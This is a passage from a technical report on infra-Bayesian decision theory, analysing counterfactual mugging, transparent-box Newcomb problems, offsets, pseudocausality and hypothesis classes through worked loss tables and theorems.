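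The best and worst outcomes are $10,100 apart. Winning the prize has loss 0, paying has loss 1, and an outcome in which no money changes hands has loss 10,000/10,100, or about 0.990. A policy of paying therefore has an expected loss of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, while a policy of refusing has a loss of 0.990 however the coin lands. In dollars, the difference is $4,950, which is Nesov's figure for the expected gain from paying.

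| Agent's policy | Prediction | Heads (50%) | Tails (50%) | Probability left | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Pay | Pays, loss 1 | Prize, loss 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pay | Refuse | Contradiction | No prize, loss 0.990 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| Refuse | Pay | Contradiction | Prize, loss 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Refuse | Refuse | Keeps $100, loss 0.990 | No prize, loss 0.990 | 1 | 0.990 |

An opponent facing an agent that pays will predict correctly, though it gains only slightly by doing so. If the coin lands tails, a wrong prediction costs the agent the $10,000 prize, and the agent has no chance to show that it would have paid. But if the coin lands heads, the agent's payment exposes the mistake and cancels a loss of 1. The agent's expected loss is therefore 0.495 under the wrong prediction and 0.5 under the correct one. The worst-case expected losses are 0.5 for paying and 0.990 for refusing,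 as in the original problem, so the agent pays.

This would not hold for a slightly different coin. If heads came up only 40% of the time, a payer's true expected loss would be 0.4, but the opponent could raise it to 0.6 × 0.990 = 0.594 by predicting refusal. The agent would still pay, because refusing still has a loss of 0.990, but it would overestimate its expected loss. In an early version of the theory, where a contradicted prediction brings infinite reward, the opponent would never predict that a payer will refuse.

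Repetition shrinks the error. A contradiction removes the whole history, including any losses the agent has already suffered, so the opponent has more to lose as the rounds go by. With the 40% coin, the payer's worst-case mean loss falls from 0.594 over one round to 0.458 over two and 0.423 over three, and it keeps falling towards 0.4 because a payer always has some chance of exposing the mistake. Both problems satisfy a condition called pseudocausality, which rules out suboptimal policies that differ from some fixed optimal policy only in situations the suboptimal policy never reaches. They satisfy it because payers do receive termite letters in XOR blackmail and refusers do see heads in counterfactual mugging.

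### After the coin has landed

All of these losses are calculated for whole policies, before the coin is tossed. The mugging gets its name from what happens after the coin lands heads. The predictor explains the rules and asks for $100, and the agent has to decide whether to pay, already knowing that it will not get the prize.

Causal decision theory recommends keeping the money because paying now cannot cause anything good. Evidential decision theory also recommends keeping it because, given heads, paying has a loss of 1 and refusing a loss of 0.990, and neither action gives any evidence about the coin. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* lists both theories as refusing and updateless decision theory as paying.

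Nesov designed the problem so that paying the $100 brings no actual benefit. The agent hears about the game only after the toss, so it can't give itself a reason to pay by signing a contract beforehand to forfeit $1,000 if it refuses. Nesov stipulated that the offer is unique, because in a repeated game paying now might improve the agent's chances of a prize later. He also stipulated that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in almost every parallel world, for readers who might otherwise pay to benefit a copy of themselves elsewhere.

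### The infra-Bayesian update

A Bayesian who sees heads discards the tails branch and scales up what is left. The infra-Bayesian update also discards the branch, but first it records how much loss the agent expected there. Aryal and colleagues state the rule for rewards. For losses, it works on pairs (θ, b), where θ is a contribution over histories and b is an offset, a fixed amount of loss. The value of a pair is $\mathbb{E}_\theta[L]+b$, and the agent judges a policy by the largest value in its set. Before the agent has observed anything, every offset is 0. When it observes h, each pair changes as follows:

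$$(\theta,\,b)\ \mapsto\ \big(\theta\cdot\mathbf{1}_h,\ \ b+\mathbb{E}_\theta[L\cdot\mathbf{1}_{\neg h}]\big).$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_h$ equals 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbf{1}_{\neg h}$ is the reverse. The update keeps the contribution's probabilities on the histories that fit and adds the expected loss on the others to the offset. A last step shifts and rescales the values so that they run from 0 to 1 again. It applies the same change to every option, so it cannot change which one is best.

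In the mugging, there is one pair to follow for each prediction. If the prediction is that the agent pays, the tails branch contains the prize, so its offset is 0.5 × 0 = 0. If the prediction is that the agent refuses, the tails branch contains no prize, so its offset is 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.495. Heads has probability 0.5 either way. Before the final rescaling, the agent that has seen heads faces these values:

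| Prediction | Offset from tails | If the agent pays | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0 | 0.5 × 1 + 0 = 0.5 | Contradiction: 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Refuse | 0.495 | Contradiction: 0 + 0.495 = 0.495 | 0.5 × 0.990 + 0.495 = 0.990 |
| **Worst case** | | **0.5** | **0.990** |

The agent pays. The four numbers are the same as before the toss, because the update moved losses from one column to another without removing any.

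Without the offsets, the worst-case loss would be 0.5 for paying and 0.495 for refusing, so the agent would keep its $100. The offsets also change the choice in the termite problem. When the letter arrives, the offset is 0.01 if the prediction is payment, because the unobserved branch is an infested house, and 0 if the prediction is refusal. With these offsets, the worst-case loss is 0.01099 for paying and 0.01 for refusing, so the owner refuses. Without them, the loss for paying falls to 0.00099 and the loss for refusing stays at 0.01, so she pays. An infra-Bayesian agent that ignored the unobserved branches would therefore make the same choice as evidential decision theory in both problems.

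Bayesians don't need offsets because they use a single distribution. In an ordinary environment, the loss on a discarded branch is then the same for every remaining option, so adding it doesn't change how the options rank. In counterfactual mugging, the two predictions have different offsets, and the agent's action determines which prediction is contradicted on the heads branch.

Aryal and colleagues implemented the rule in a program and tested it on four simulated problems, each with two levers that pay out at fixed but unknown rates. With one member in its set, the program made the same choices as a Bayesian agent and had the same regret. This is a good check that the rule generalises Bayesian updating, but it doesn't test the mugging. The program's version of Newcomb's problem gives it the full payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it has nothing to update on.

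### Dynamic consistency

An agent is dynamically consistent if its later preferences between plans agree with its earlier ones. The homeowner who follows evidential decision theory is not dynamically consistent, and neither is a causal decision theorist who would sign Nesov's contract before the coin toss but refuses to pay after it. A theorem from 2020 shows that an infra-Bayesian agent is dynamically consistent.

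Let π be any policy and h any history that it could produce. Let $\pi_h$ be the part of π that applies after h, and $\pi_{\neg h}$ the part that applies everywhere else. Let π′ be another way of continuing after h, and let $\pi_{\neg h}\cdot\pi'$ be π with $\pi_h$ replaced by π′. By the theorem, if the updated agent considers $\pi_h$ better than π′, then the agent at the outset considers π better than $\pi_{\neg h}\cdot\pi'$. The same holds for "worse" and "equally good".

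The reason is a simple relation between the two scores. Write V for the worst-case loss at the outset and $V_h$ for the worst-case loss after the update. Then

$$V(\pi_{\neg h}\cdot\pi')=C+P\cdot V_h(\pi'),$$

where C and P do not depend on π′. P has to be positive for the update to exist at all, and it plays roughly the part that the probability of h plays in Bayes' rule. Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant preserves every ranking.

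The guarantee requires the agent to calculate an offset, and to do that it has to know what it would have done and lost in the branches it never saw. In the mugging this is easy because the agent makes no choices after tails. For a long-lived agent, the number of such branches is enormous, and the theory's developers concede that real agents do not know this much about themselves. The theorem also takes the hypothesis as given, so it doesn't explain how an agent that had never imagined such a predictor would come to have the right model of one.

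Offsets can matter even when nobody predicts anything. Suppose a tenant farmer has no idea how likely a dry year is. The landlord tosses a coin to decide who chooses the crop. On tails, the landlord plants rice, which loses 1 in a dry year and 0 in a wet one. On heads, the farmer chooses between millet, which loses 0.2 in a dry year and 0.8 in a wet one, and maize, which loses 0.6 in a dry year and 0.4 in a wet one.

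Before the toss, the worst case for both plans is a dry year. The expected loss is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 for millet and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 for maize, so the farmer plans on millet. After heads, a farmer who forgets about the rice compares a worst-case loss of 0.8 for millet with 0.6 for maize and switches to maize. A farmer who carries forward an offset of 0.5 for a dry year and 0 for a wet one stays with millet.

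Any agent that judges by the worst case over a set of distributions needs something like the offset to stick to its plans, so the offset is not just a device for getting the right answer about predictors. This doesn't settle whether the agent should stick to its plans. Someone who thinks it foolish to pay the mugger may think it equally foolish to choose a crop because of rice that nobody planted.

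### Should the agent act on what it now knows?

The case against paying is that the coin has landed, so the agent's probability for heads is now 1, and given heads it loses $100 by paying and gains nothing. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009), a post addressed to readers who would pay, questions where the two probabilities of 1/2 in the calculation come from. They were correct until the predictor announced the result, so an agent that still uses them seems to be ignoring something it knows.

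Defenders of the updateless approach reply that the agent does use its observation, since its policy specifies a separate action for heads and it pays only because it has seen heads. The probabilities of one half are the weights each branch has in the policy's score, not the agent's current beliefs about the coin. Soares and Fallenstein add that an agent choosing among policies can always choose the policy of doing whatever looks best after each observation. Choosing among policies therefore never gives a worse score than deciding afresh after each observation, which cannot always reproduce the best policy.

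That is true, but as with the computer virus, the objector can accept every score and still ask why a calculation made before the toss should matter to someone who has already seen the coin land heads.

Readers of Nesov's post offered several arguments for why the other branch should matter. One asked the others to imagine being in that branch and hearing the predictor apologise that it would have given them $10,000, but they refused to pay when it simulated them. Anyone hearing this would wish to be the sort of person who pays, which requires paying when asked. Another reader replied that nobody in the story is in that position, because the coin didn't land that way.

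A third reader offered an everyday version. A lottery company comes to your door with its last two tickets, one of which wins $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour buys one for you for $100, and it loses. It seems you should pay him back, but other readers replied that you have a friendship to keep up with him, and that the story leaves it unclear whether he would have given you the winnings only if you were someone who would repay him after a loss. The example shows that people will pay for a gamble that has already failed, but not that they do so for the updateless reason.

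A symmetric version of counterfactual mugging makes a better argument for paying. The predictor asks for $100 whether the coin lands heads or tails, then gives the agent $10,000 if it would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 either way. An agent that considers only the actual branch always refuses, because paying there cannot earn it the $10,000, and it ends up with nothing. Always paying therefore does better in both branches, so the argument doesn't require accepting a loss in one branch for a gain in the other.

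This weakens the case for the principle that only the actual branch counts, but it doesn't quite settle the original game, in which a payer who sees heads finishes $100 behind a refuser who sees heads. An objector can also treat the matter as one of values, since an agent might not care what would have happened to it in situations that it knows did not arise. Such an agent has no contradictory beliefs, and the consistency theorem gives it no reason to change its mind, because the offset counts exactly the losses that it doesn't care about. However, it will want to commit its future self to paying whenever it expects a game like this, and anyone designing an agent before the toss would rather build one that pays.

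Even for an agent that accepts the updateless reply, whether to pay depends on which predictors it thought it might meet. Another of Nesov's readers proposed a rival predictor that gives $10,000 to agents that would refuse the mugger and asks nothing of anyone. Suppose that, beforehand, the agent expects to meet this rival with probability p and the mugger otherwise. A policy of paying is then worth $4,950 × (1 − p) on average, and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. This calculation still applies after an updateless agent meets the mugger, because an agent that gives weight to the coin result that did not occur must also give weight to the rival it did not meet.

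## Transparent boxes and a perfect predictor

In XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging, every false prediction had some chance of being exposed. If both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, a false prediction can hurt the agent with no chance of being exposed. Whether this happens depends on which of the agent's possible reactions the predictor considers.

### Four policies

The small box always holds a thousand dollars, and the large box holds either a million or nothing. The agent sees the contents of both before it chooses, so its policy must specify one choice for an empty large box and one for a full one. An agent with policy $\pi_{ij}$ takes $i$ boxes if the large box is empty and $j$ boxes if it is full.

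| Policy | On seeing the large box empty | On seeing the large box full |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{11}$ | One-box, 0 dollars | One-box, 1,000,000 dollars |
| $\pi_{12}$ | One-box, 0 dollars | Two-box, 1,001,000 dollars |
| $\pi_{21}$ | Two-box, 1,000 dollars | One-box, 1,000,000 dollars |
| $\pi_{22}$ | Two-box, 1,000 dollars | Two-box, 1,001,000 dollars |

In one version of the transparent-box problem, the best policy includes one-boxing even when the agent can see that the box is empty. An agent that does so gets nothing, although it could have taken a thousand dollars.

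### A predictor that considers the empty box

In the first version, the predictor leaves the large box empty if and only if it predicts that the agent would two-box if it saw that box empty. Policies $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{12}$ therefore lead to a full box, and $\pi_{21}$ and $\pi_{22}$ to an empty one. The losses on the finer scale from the closed-box problem are 0 for \$1,001,000, about 0.001 for \$1,000,000, about 0.999 for \$1,000 and 1 for \$0.

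As before, an opponent in the infra-Bayesian model chooses the prediction, and contradictions count as loss 0. Each column below corresponds to a possible prediction and the resulting state of the large box.

| Agent's policy | $\pi_{11}$ (full) | $\pi_{12}$ (full) | $\pi_{21}$ (empty) | $\pi_{22}$ (empty) | Worst case | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{11}$ | 0.001 | Contradiction | Contradiction | Contradiction | 0.001 | 0.001 |
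| $\pi_{12}$ | Contradiction | 0 | Contradiction | Contradiction | 0 | 0 |
| $\pi_{21}$ | 0.001 | Contradiction | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| $\pi_{22}$ | Contradiction | 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The last two columns agree in every row, so the infra-Bayesian agent chooses $\pi_{12}$, the optimal policy. An agent with this policy would refuse the thousand dollars if it saw an empty box, so it never sees one. Instead, it sees the million and takes both boxes.

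Some false predictions go undetected here. If the agent's policy is $\pi_{21}$ and the opponent predicts $\pi_{11}$, the large box is full, the agent takes only that box, and nobody finds out that the agent would have two-boxed if it had been empty. But this mistake gives the agent a million dollars, so the opponent has no reason to make it.

Causal decision theory recommends two-boxing in this version, because taking both boxes brings a thousand dollars more whatever the agent sees. Its followers therefore get only a thousand dollars. Evidential decision theory can't evaluate one-boxing when the box is empty, because with a perfect predictor that event has probability zero and the expected loss conditional on it is undefined. If the agent doubts the predictor even slightly, the conditional loss is defined, but the agent can already see what is in the boxes and two-boxes for the same reason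 as the causal theorist.

### A predictor that considers the full box

The second version changes only the predictor's rule. The predictor now puts the million in the large box if and only if it predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing that box full. Policies $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{21}$ lead to a full box, and $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{22}$ to an empty one. No agent can leave with \$1,001,000, because one that would take both boxes on seeing the large box full never sees it full. The best possible outcome is therefore \$1,000,000, which gets loss 0, while \$1,000 gets loss 0.999 and \$0 gets loss 1.

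| Agent's policy | $\pi_{11}$ (full) | $\pi_{21}$ (full) | $\pi_{12}$ (empty) | $\pi_{22}$ (empty) | Worst case | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{11}$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | Contradiction | 1 | 0 |
| $\pi_{12}$ | Contradiction | Contradiction | 1 | Contradiction | 1 | 1 |
| $\pi_{21}$ | 0 | 0 | Contradiction | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0 |
| $\pi_{22}$ | Contradiction | Contradiction | Contradiction | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

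This time the last two columns differ. In the original problem, policies that one-box on a full box have a loss of 0, whatever they do on an empty one. In the model, policies that two-box on an empty box have a worst-case loss of 0.999 and policies that one-box on an empty box have a worst-case loss of 1, whatever they do on a full one.

In the row for $\pi_{21}$, if the opponent predicts $\pi_{22}$, the prediction is false because the agent would one-box on a full box. But a predictor that expects two-boxing on a full box leaves the box empty. The agent sees the empty box and takes both, as $\pi_{22}$ prescribes. It would contradict the prediction only by one-boxing on a full box, which it never sees. The probability of a contradiction is therefore zero, and the whole loss of 0.999 counts.

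The result is worse for $\pi_{11}$, which is also optimal in the original problem. If the opponent predicts $\pi_{12}$, the agent sees an empty box and gets nothing, again as predicted. In this model, an optimal policy therefore ranks below always two-boxing.

An infra-Bayesian agent is indifferent between $\pi_{21}$ and $\pi_{22}$. With a real perfect predictor, the agent gets a million dollars if it picks $\pi_{21}$, because the predictor fills the box, and a thousand if it picks $\pi_{22}$. A rule that breaks ties by the loss under a correct prediction would select $\pi_{21}$, but the agent would still expect to find the box empty. It would therefore accept two thousand dollars to stay out of the game and give up a million. Playing the game many times doesn't help, because the opponent can make the same false prediction each time.

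If we cross out by hand every prediction that differs from the agent's policy, we get the right answer here. The remaining losses are 0 for $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{21}$, 1 for $\pi_{12}$ and 0.999 for $\pi_{22}$, as in the original problem.

### Pseudocausality

The two versions differ in pseudocausality, the requirement that every suboptimal policy depart from some fixed optimal policy in a situation it actually reaches. To state it exactly, let $C_\pi$ be the set of histories compatible with π, meaning those in which every action is the one π prescribes, whatever the observations. Let $\mathrm{supp}(\nu^\pi)$ be the set of histories that have positive probability when the agent follows π and the predictor predicts π. A Newcomb-like problem ν with loss function L satisfies pseudocausality if

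$$\exists\,\pi^*\ \text{optimal for }\nu\ \text{ such that }\ \forall\pi\in\Pi_H:\quad \mathrm{supp}(\nu^\pi)\subseteq C_{\pi^*}\ \Rightarrow\ \pi\ \text{is optimal for }\nu.$$

In the full-box version, there are two candidates for $\pi^*$, $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{21}$, and both fail. An agent that follows $\pi_{12}$ always has the history "empty, one-box, nothing". This history is compatible with $\pi_{11}$, which also one-boxes on empty, but $\pi_{12}$ is not optimal. Likewise, an agent that follows $\pi_{22}$ always has the history "empty, two-box, thousand", which is compatible with $\pi_{21}$, but $\pi_{22}$ is not optimal. Pseudocausality therefore fails.

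The empty-box version has only one optimal policy, $\pi_{12}$, which is compatible with one-boxing when the box is empty and two-boxing when it is full. Policy $\pi_{11}$ always leads to one-boxing on a full box, while $\pi_{21}$ and $\pi_{22}$ always lead to two-boxing on an empty one. Neither of these histories is compatible with $\pi_{12}$, so pseudocausality holds.

A short argument shows why a failure of the condition is fatal for the model. Suppose π is suboptimal and every history in $\mathrm{supp}(\nu^\pi)$ is compatible with the optimal policy $\pi^*$. Let the agent follow $\pi^*$ and let the opponent predict π. The first observation comes from ν with π as its input. The agent responds as π would, because the two policies agree everywhere that π leads. The same is true in every later round, so no contradiction ever occurs, and the agent faces exactly the distribution $\nu^\pi$, with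 no probability missing. Its worst-case loss is therefore at least

$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu^\pi}[L]\ >\ \mathbb{E}_{\nu^{\pi^*}}[L].$$

If pseudocausality fails, this happens to every optimal policy. A suboptimal policy's worst-case loss in the model is at least its true loss, since the opponent can always predict correctly. So no policy in the model has a worst-case loss as low as the true optimum. When pseudocausality holds, the model can still overestimate losses in a single round, as it did in counterfactual mugging with a biased coin, but over many rounds its optimal loss approaches the true one.

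### Worsening a bad situation or a good one

Both transparent problems have a perfect predictor, and in both the optimal policy gives up a thousand dollars in some situation. In 2020, Appel and Kosoy explained the difference between the problems by the purpose of this sacrifice. An agent can make a bad situation worse in order to make it impossible, or make a good situation worse in order to make it possible. Perfect predictors cause trouble for the theory only in the second case.

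An agent facing an empty box is in a bad situation, and refusing the thousand dollars makes it worse. But in the empty-box version, this refusal prevents the situation from arising. If the opponent falsely predicts that the agent would take both boxes and leaves the box empty, the agent can prove the prediction wrong by refusing the thousand dollars. The trading program that refuses to pay the researcher with the virus is in the same position.

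In the full-box version, finding the box full is good for the agent, and leaving the thousand dollars behind makes the outcome slightly worse. But the box is filled because the agent is willing to leave that money. If the predictor wrongly predicts that the agent would take the thousand dollars, the agent never sees a full box, which is the only situation where it could have proved the predictor wrong.

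Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, belongs with the full-box version. A driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert, can tell perfectly whether the traveller would pay for the ride on reaching town, and gives a lift only to those who would. Once in town, the traveller is already safe and would lose money by paying, but only travellers who would pay get there. If the driver mistook a payer for a refuser, the payer would stay in the desert and have no chance to pay. The refuser's history of being left behind is therefore compatible with the policy of paying, so pseudocausality fails.

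### Four classes of hypothesis

So far, this report has described pseudocausality as a property of decision problems. Appel and Kosoy originally defined it as a property of an agent's beliefs, in a classification of the ways results can depend on a policy. The classification uses a belief function Θ, which assigns to each policy π a set Θ(π) of probability distributions over histories. (The full definition also allows contributions and offsets.) A belief function that meets certain technical conditions is called a hypothesis, and hypotheses fall into four classes.

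A **causal** hypothesis comes from a set of ordinary environments, which receive only the agent's actions. For every distribution in Θ(π), there must be a single environment that produces it under π and produces some member of Θ(π′) under any other policy π′. Newcomb's problem with a closed box is causal because, for the agent, it is equivalent to an ordinary environment.

A **pseudocausal** hypothesis satisfies a weaker requirement. If a distribution is in Θ(π), and π′ could also have produced every history that the distribution gives positive probability, then the distribution must also be in Θ(π′). This means the agent's results can't depend on what it would do in situations of probability zero. Counterfactual mugging is pseudocausal but not causal. An ordinary environment can't withhold the prize from refusers after tails, because the agent takes no action there that would distinguish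 a refuser from a payer.

Under an acausal hypothesis, the results can depend on the policy in any way that meets the technical conditions. Appel and Kosoy classify the full-box problem as acausal.

**Surcausal.** A surcausal hypothesis is a causal one that also allows infinitesimal probabilities.

The full-box problem shows what the pseudocausal requirement does. Written directly as a belief function, the problem gives each policy one certain history:

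$$\begin{aligned}
\Theta(\pi_{11})=\Theta(\pi_{21})&=\{\text{full, one-box, million}\},\\
\Theta(\pi_{12})&=\{\text{empty, one-box, nothing}\},\\
\Theta(\pi_{22})&=\{\text{empty, two-box, thousand}\}.
\end{aligned}$$

Policy $\pi_{21}$ could have produced the history in $\Theta(\pi_{22})$, so a pseudocausal hypothesis would have to include that history in $\Theta(\pi_{21})$ too. For the same reason, it would have to include "empty, one-box, nothing" in $\Theta(\pi_{11})$. With these additions, the worst-case losses become 1 for $\pi_{11}$ and 0.999 for $\pi_{21}$, as in the table. The infra-Bayesian model in effect replaces the true belief function with the nearest pseudocausal one.

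The condition on beliefs is stricter than the condition on problems. A belief has to work for every loss function, including one that punishes the agent for receiving a million dollars, while the condition on problems considers only the problem's own loss function. The empty-box version also violates the condition on beliefs, because "full, one-box, million" is in $\Theta(\pi_{11})$ and is compatible with $\pi_{21}$, but isn't in $\Theta(\pi_{21})$. Under the problem's own loss function, adding this outcome to $\Theta(\pi_{21})$ doesn't change the worst case, because it is better than the outcome already there.

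### What a step-by-step model can represent

Storing more in the infra-Bayesian model's hidden states can't fix it, according to a theorem from later work on the theory. The theorem covers any model with a set of possible starting states and a rule that takes the current state and the agent's action and returns the possibilities for the next state and observation. If the rule is well behaved enough for the process to run forever, the resulting belief function is always pseudocausal. The model for the full-box problem already stores the whole predicted policy, and it still can't represent the problem.

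The same work describes each class by the hidden state it needs. Causal hypotheses need an environment, which responds to each action, and pseudocausal hypotheses need a destiny, which is a complete history fixed in advance. If the agent acts as its destiny prescribes, it receives the next observation in that history; otherwise, there is a contradiction. An agent with a pseudocausal hypothesis can therefore influence the world only by making bad destinies inconsistent with its behaviour. It cannot rule out the destiny "empty, two-box, thousand" if it would take both boxes on seeing an empty box.

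Acausal hypotheses need a state that contains both a destiny and the policy that led to it. Before its first action, the agent must also update the starting state on the fact that its own policy is π. In the full-box problem, this update removes every state with a different stored policy, just as a modeller would by hand. An environment model that receives only actions lacks the information needed for this update.

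### Two ways to expose the false prediction

One repair gives the agent some chance of reaching the situation where the prediction is wrong. Appel and Kosoy's version uses exploration, which in reinforcement learning means occasionally taking an action other than the intended one. Suppose that, with small probability ε, a coin makes the agent do the opposite of what it intended. The predictor knows how the coin lands and predicts the agent's intention.

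Suppose the agent's intended policy is $\pi_{21}$ and the predictor predicts $\pi_{22}$. If the coin has no effect, the box is empty, and the agent takes both boxes as predicted. If the coin reverses the agent's choice, the predictor reasons that an agent intending to two-box on a full box will end up one-boxing, so it fills the box. The agent sees the full box and intends to take only that one, but ends up taking both because of the coin. Its intention contradicts the prediction, so the error is revealed with probability ε.

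In this set-up, every false prediction has at least that much chance of exposure. In the early version of the theory, a contradiction brings infinite reward (Nirvana), so the opponent must predict correctly. The drawback is that the agent occasionally reverses its choices. With a correct prediction, $\pi_{11}$ now has a loss of 0.999ε and $\pi_{21}$ a loss of ε, compared with 0.999(1 − ε) for $\pi_{22}$, so for small ε the agent still one-boxes on a full box. If a contradiction only counts as loss 0, a small chance of exposure deters the opponent much less, and the difficulty is the same as with a predictor that sometimes errs.

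The other repair changes the probabilities and leaves the agent's behaviour intact. Suppose that when the predictor expects the agent to two-box on seeing a full box, it still fills the box by mistake with probability ε. If contradictions carry infinite reward, falsely predicting $\pi_{22}$ against an agent that follows $\pi_{21}$ gives the agent an infinite expected reward for every positive ε. The opponent gains from the false prediction only in the limit, at ε = 0, where the agent gets a thousand dollars.

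Appel and Kosoy closed this gap with surmeasures. A surmeasure is an ordinary measure over histories plus a label, "possible" or "impossible", for each history that ends in Nirvana. Any such history with positive probability must be labeled "possible". One with probability zero can also be labeled "possible", and its probability is then treated as infinitesimal, written $0^+$. The opponent avoids these histories too, because even an infinitesimal chance of infinite reward counts as infinitely good for the agent.

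Surmeasures also need a new distance. If two of them differ on whether some Nirvana history is possible, they are at least $\gamma^t$ apart, where γ is a discount factor below 1 and t is the length of the shortest history on which they differ. A sequence of predictors with ever smaller error rates then converges to one with an error rate of $0^+$, not to one that can't err. With this addition, the full-box problem becomes a set of environments again, and the agent one-boxes when it sees that the box is full. Appel and Kosoy proved that every acausal hypothesis has a surcausal equivalent, just as every pseudocausal hypothesis becomes causal when the modeller adds Nirvana.

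The repair works only if Nirvana gives infinite reward, which is dangerous for an agent unsure which hypothesis is true. If Nirvana has loss 0 instead, an infinitesimal chance of it makes an infinitesimal difference, and the opponent goes back to predicting $\pi_{22}$. The later reformulation of the theory keeps the causal, pseudocausal and acausal classes but drops the surcausal one.

### Beliefs that take the policy as input

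An agent can use the acausal hypothesis as it stands if we don't require the world to be described as a set of environments. The agent scores each policy π by the worst member of the set Θ(π). In the full-box problem, each set has one member, which gives the correct losses of 0, 1, 0 and 0.999. Updating with offsets also works for acausal hypotheses, and the theorem on dynamic consistency covers them.

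Appel and Kosoy proved that this procedure reproduces updateless choice in general. Let S be a set of environments that may each depend on the agent's policy, as ν does, and let $e^\pi$ be the distribution over histories that e produces when the agent follows π. Let $\Theta$ be the acausal hypothesis built by collecting, for each policy, the distributions $e^\pi$ for every e in S. The theorem, stated for losses, is that for every loss function L,

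$$\arg\min_{\pi}\ \sup_{e\in S}\ \mathbb{E}_{e^\pi}[L]\ =\ \arg\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\Theta(\pi)}[L].$$

If S contains only one environment, the left-hand side is the set of policies that are optimal for the problem, so the agent chooses as updateless decision theory does. If S contains several environments, the agent chooses the policy with the best guarantee across all of them.

For instance, suppose an agent knows that it faces one of the two transparent problems but doesn't know which. On the finer scale, the losses in the empty-box and full-box versions are 0.001 and 0.001 for $\pi_{11}$, 0 and 1 for $\pi_{12}$, 0.999 and 0.001 for $\pi_{21}$, and 0.999 and 0.999 for $\pi_{22}$. The policy with the best guarantee is $\pi_{11}$, which always one-boxes and earns a million dollars either way.

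The theorem's one substantial requirement is that very late changes to the policy have little effect now. For every δ > 0, there must be a number of rounds n such that switching between any two policies that agree for the first n rounds changes the current probabilities by at most δ in every environment in S. Problems with a finite horizon meet this requirement automatically. In an endless series of Newcomb problems, the requirement allows a predictor that fills today's box only if the agent would one-box for the next hundred rounds, but not one that fills it only if the agent would one-box forever, because a single lapse in the remote future would then empty today's box.

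Without a requirement like this, there may be no best policy. Suppose a predictor sets the agent's loss at 1/n if the agent would first take both boxes on day n, and at 1 if it would never do so. Any policy that eventually two-boxes has a higher loss than one that waits a day longer, but waiting forever gives a loss of 1, the same as two-boxing on day 1.

This theorem, like the one on dynamic consistency, assumes the hypothesis and requires the agent to know its whole policy, including what it would do in front of boxes it will never see.

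## Transparent boxes and a predictor that sometimes errs

The infra-Bayesian model fails when a perfect predictor predicts what the agent would do on seeing a full box, because nothing exposes a false prediction of two-boxing. If the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake, the agent has a chance to expose the false prediction. That chance hardly helps in a single episode, because a contradiction counts only as loss 0, but over many episodes it is enough to restore the right answer.

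### One episode

The predictor still fills the large box whenever it expects the agent to one-box on seeing it full. When it expects two-boxing, it now fills the box with probability ε and otherwise leaves it empty. An agent can therefore get \$1,001,000 again, so the losses are those of the finer scale. The loss from getting \$1,000 is β, about 0.999, and the loss from getting \$1,000,000 is 1 − β.

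As before, $\pi_{ij}$ takes $i$ boxes if the large box is empty and $j$ if it is full. The table gives the losses for ε = 0.01, with contradictions counted as 0.

| Agent's policy | Predicts $\pi_{11}$ or $\pi_{21}$ | Predicts $\pi_{12}$ | Predicts $\pi_{22}$ | Worst case | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{11}$ | 0.001 | 0.990 | 0 | 0.990 | 0.001 |
| $\pi_{12}$ | 0 | 0.990 | 0 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
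| $\pi_{21}$ | 0.001 | 0 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.001 |
| $\pi_{22}$ | 0 | 0 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

Always two-boxing ($\pi_{22}$) and two-boxing only when the box is empty ($\pi_{21}$) tie for the lowest worst-case loss, (1 − ε)β. The opponent predicts $\pi_{22}$ against both. With probability 0.99 the box is empty, and both policies take the thousand dollars as predicted. They differ only in the remaining 1%, when the box is full. An agent following $\pi_{22}$ then takes both boxes, for a loss of 0, while one following $\pi_{21}$ leaves the small box, which contradicts the prediction and also counts as a loss of 0.

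In the original problem, an agent that follows $\pi_{21}$ gets a million dollars every time, while one that always two-boxes averages \$11,000. One-boxing on a full box is optimal for any ε below 0.999. An updateless agent would do this in a single episode, but an infra-Bayesian agent playing once has no reason to prefer it.

### Many episodes

Now suppose the agent plays n episodes, the predictor makes a new prediction in each, and the agent's loss is the mean over all episodes. The predictor predicts $\pi_{22}$ correctly every time, so the mean loss stays at (1 − ε)β.

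For $\pi_{21}$ the opponent has a harder choice, since a contradiction in any episode removes the whole history. Each time the opponent falsely predicts $\pi_{22}$, a fraction ε of the remaining probability disappears. After k false predictions, only $(1-\varepsilon)^k$ of it is left. In what is left, the agent got a thousand dollars in k episodes and a million in the other n − k, so its expected mean loss is

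$$W_n(k)=(1-\varepsilon)^k\left[\frac{k}{n}\,\beta+\Big(1-\frac{k}{n}\Big)(1-\beta)\right].$$

The worst case for $\pi_{21}$ is the largest value of $W_n(k)$ for k from 0 to n. Which episodes the opponent picks doesn't matter, and the opponent gains nothing by randomising, because a mixture can't do better than its best component. The formula and the figures below are derived here, not taken from a published source. They use ε = 0.01.

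| Episodes | $\pi_{22}$ | $\pi_{21}$, mispredicted every time | $\pi_{21}$, worst case | Mispredictions in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.989 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.989 | 0.366 | 0.366 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 0.989 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.004 | 89 |

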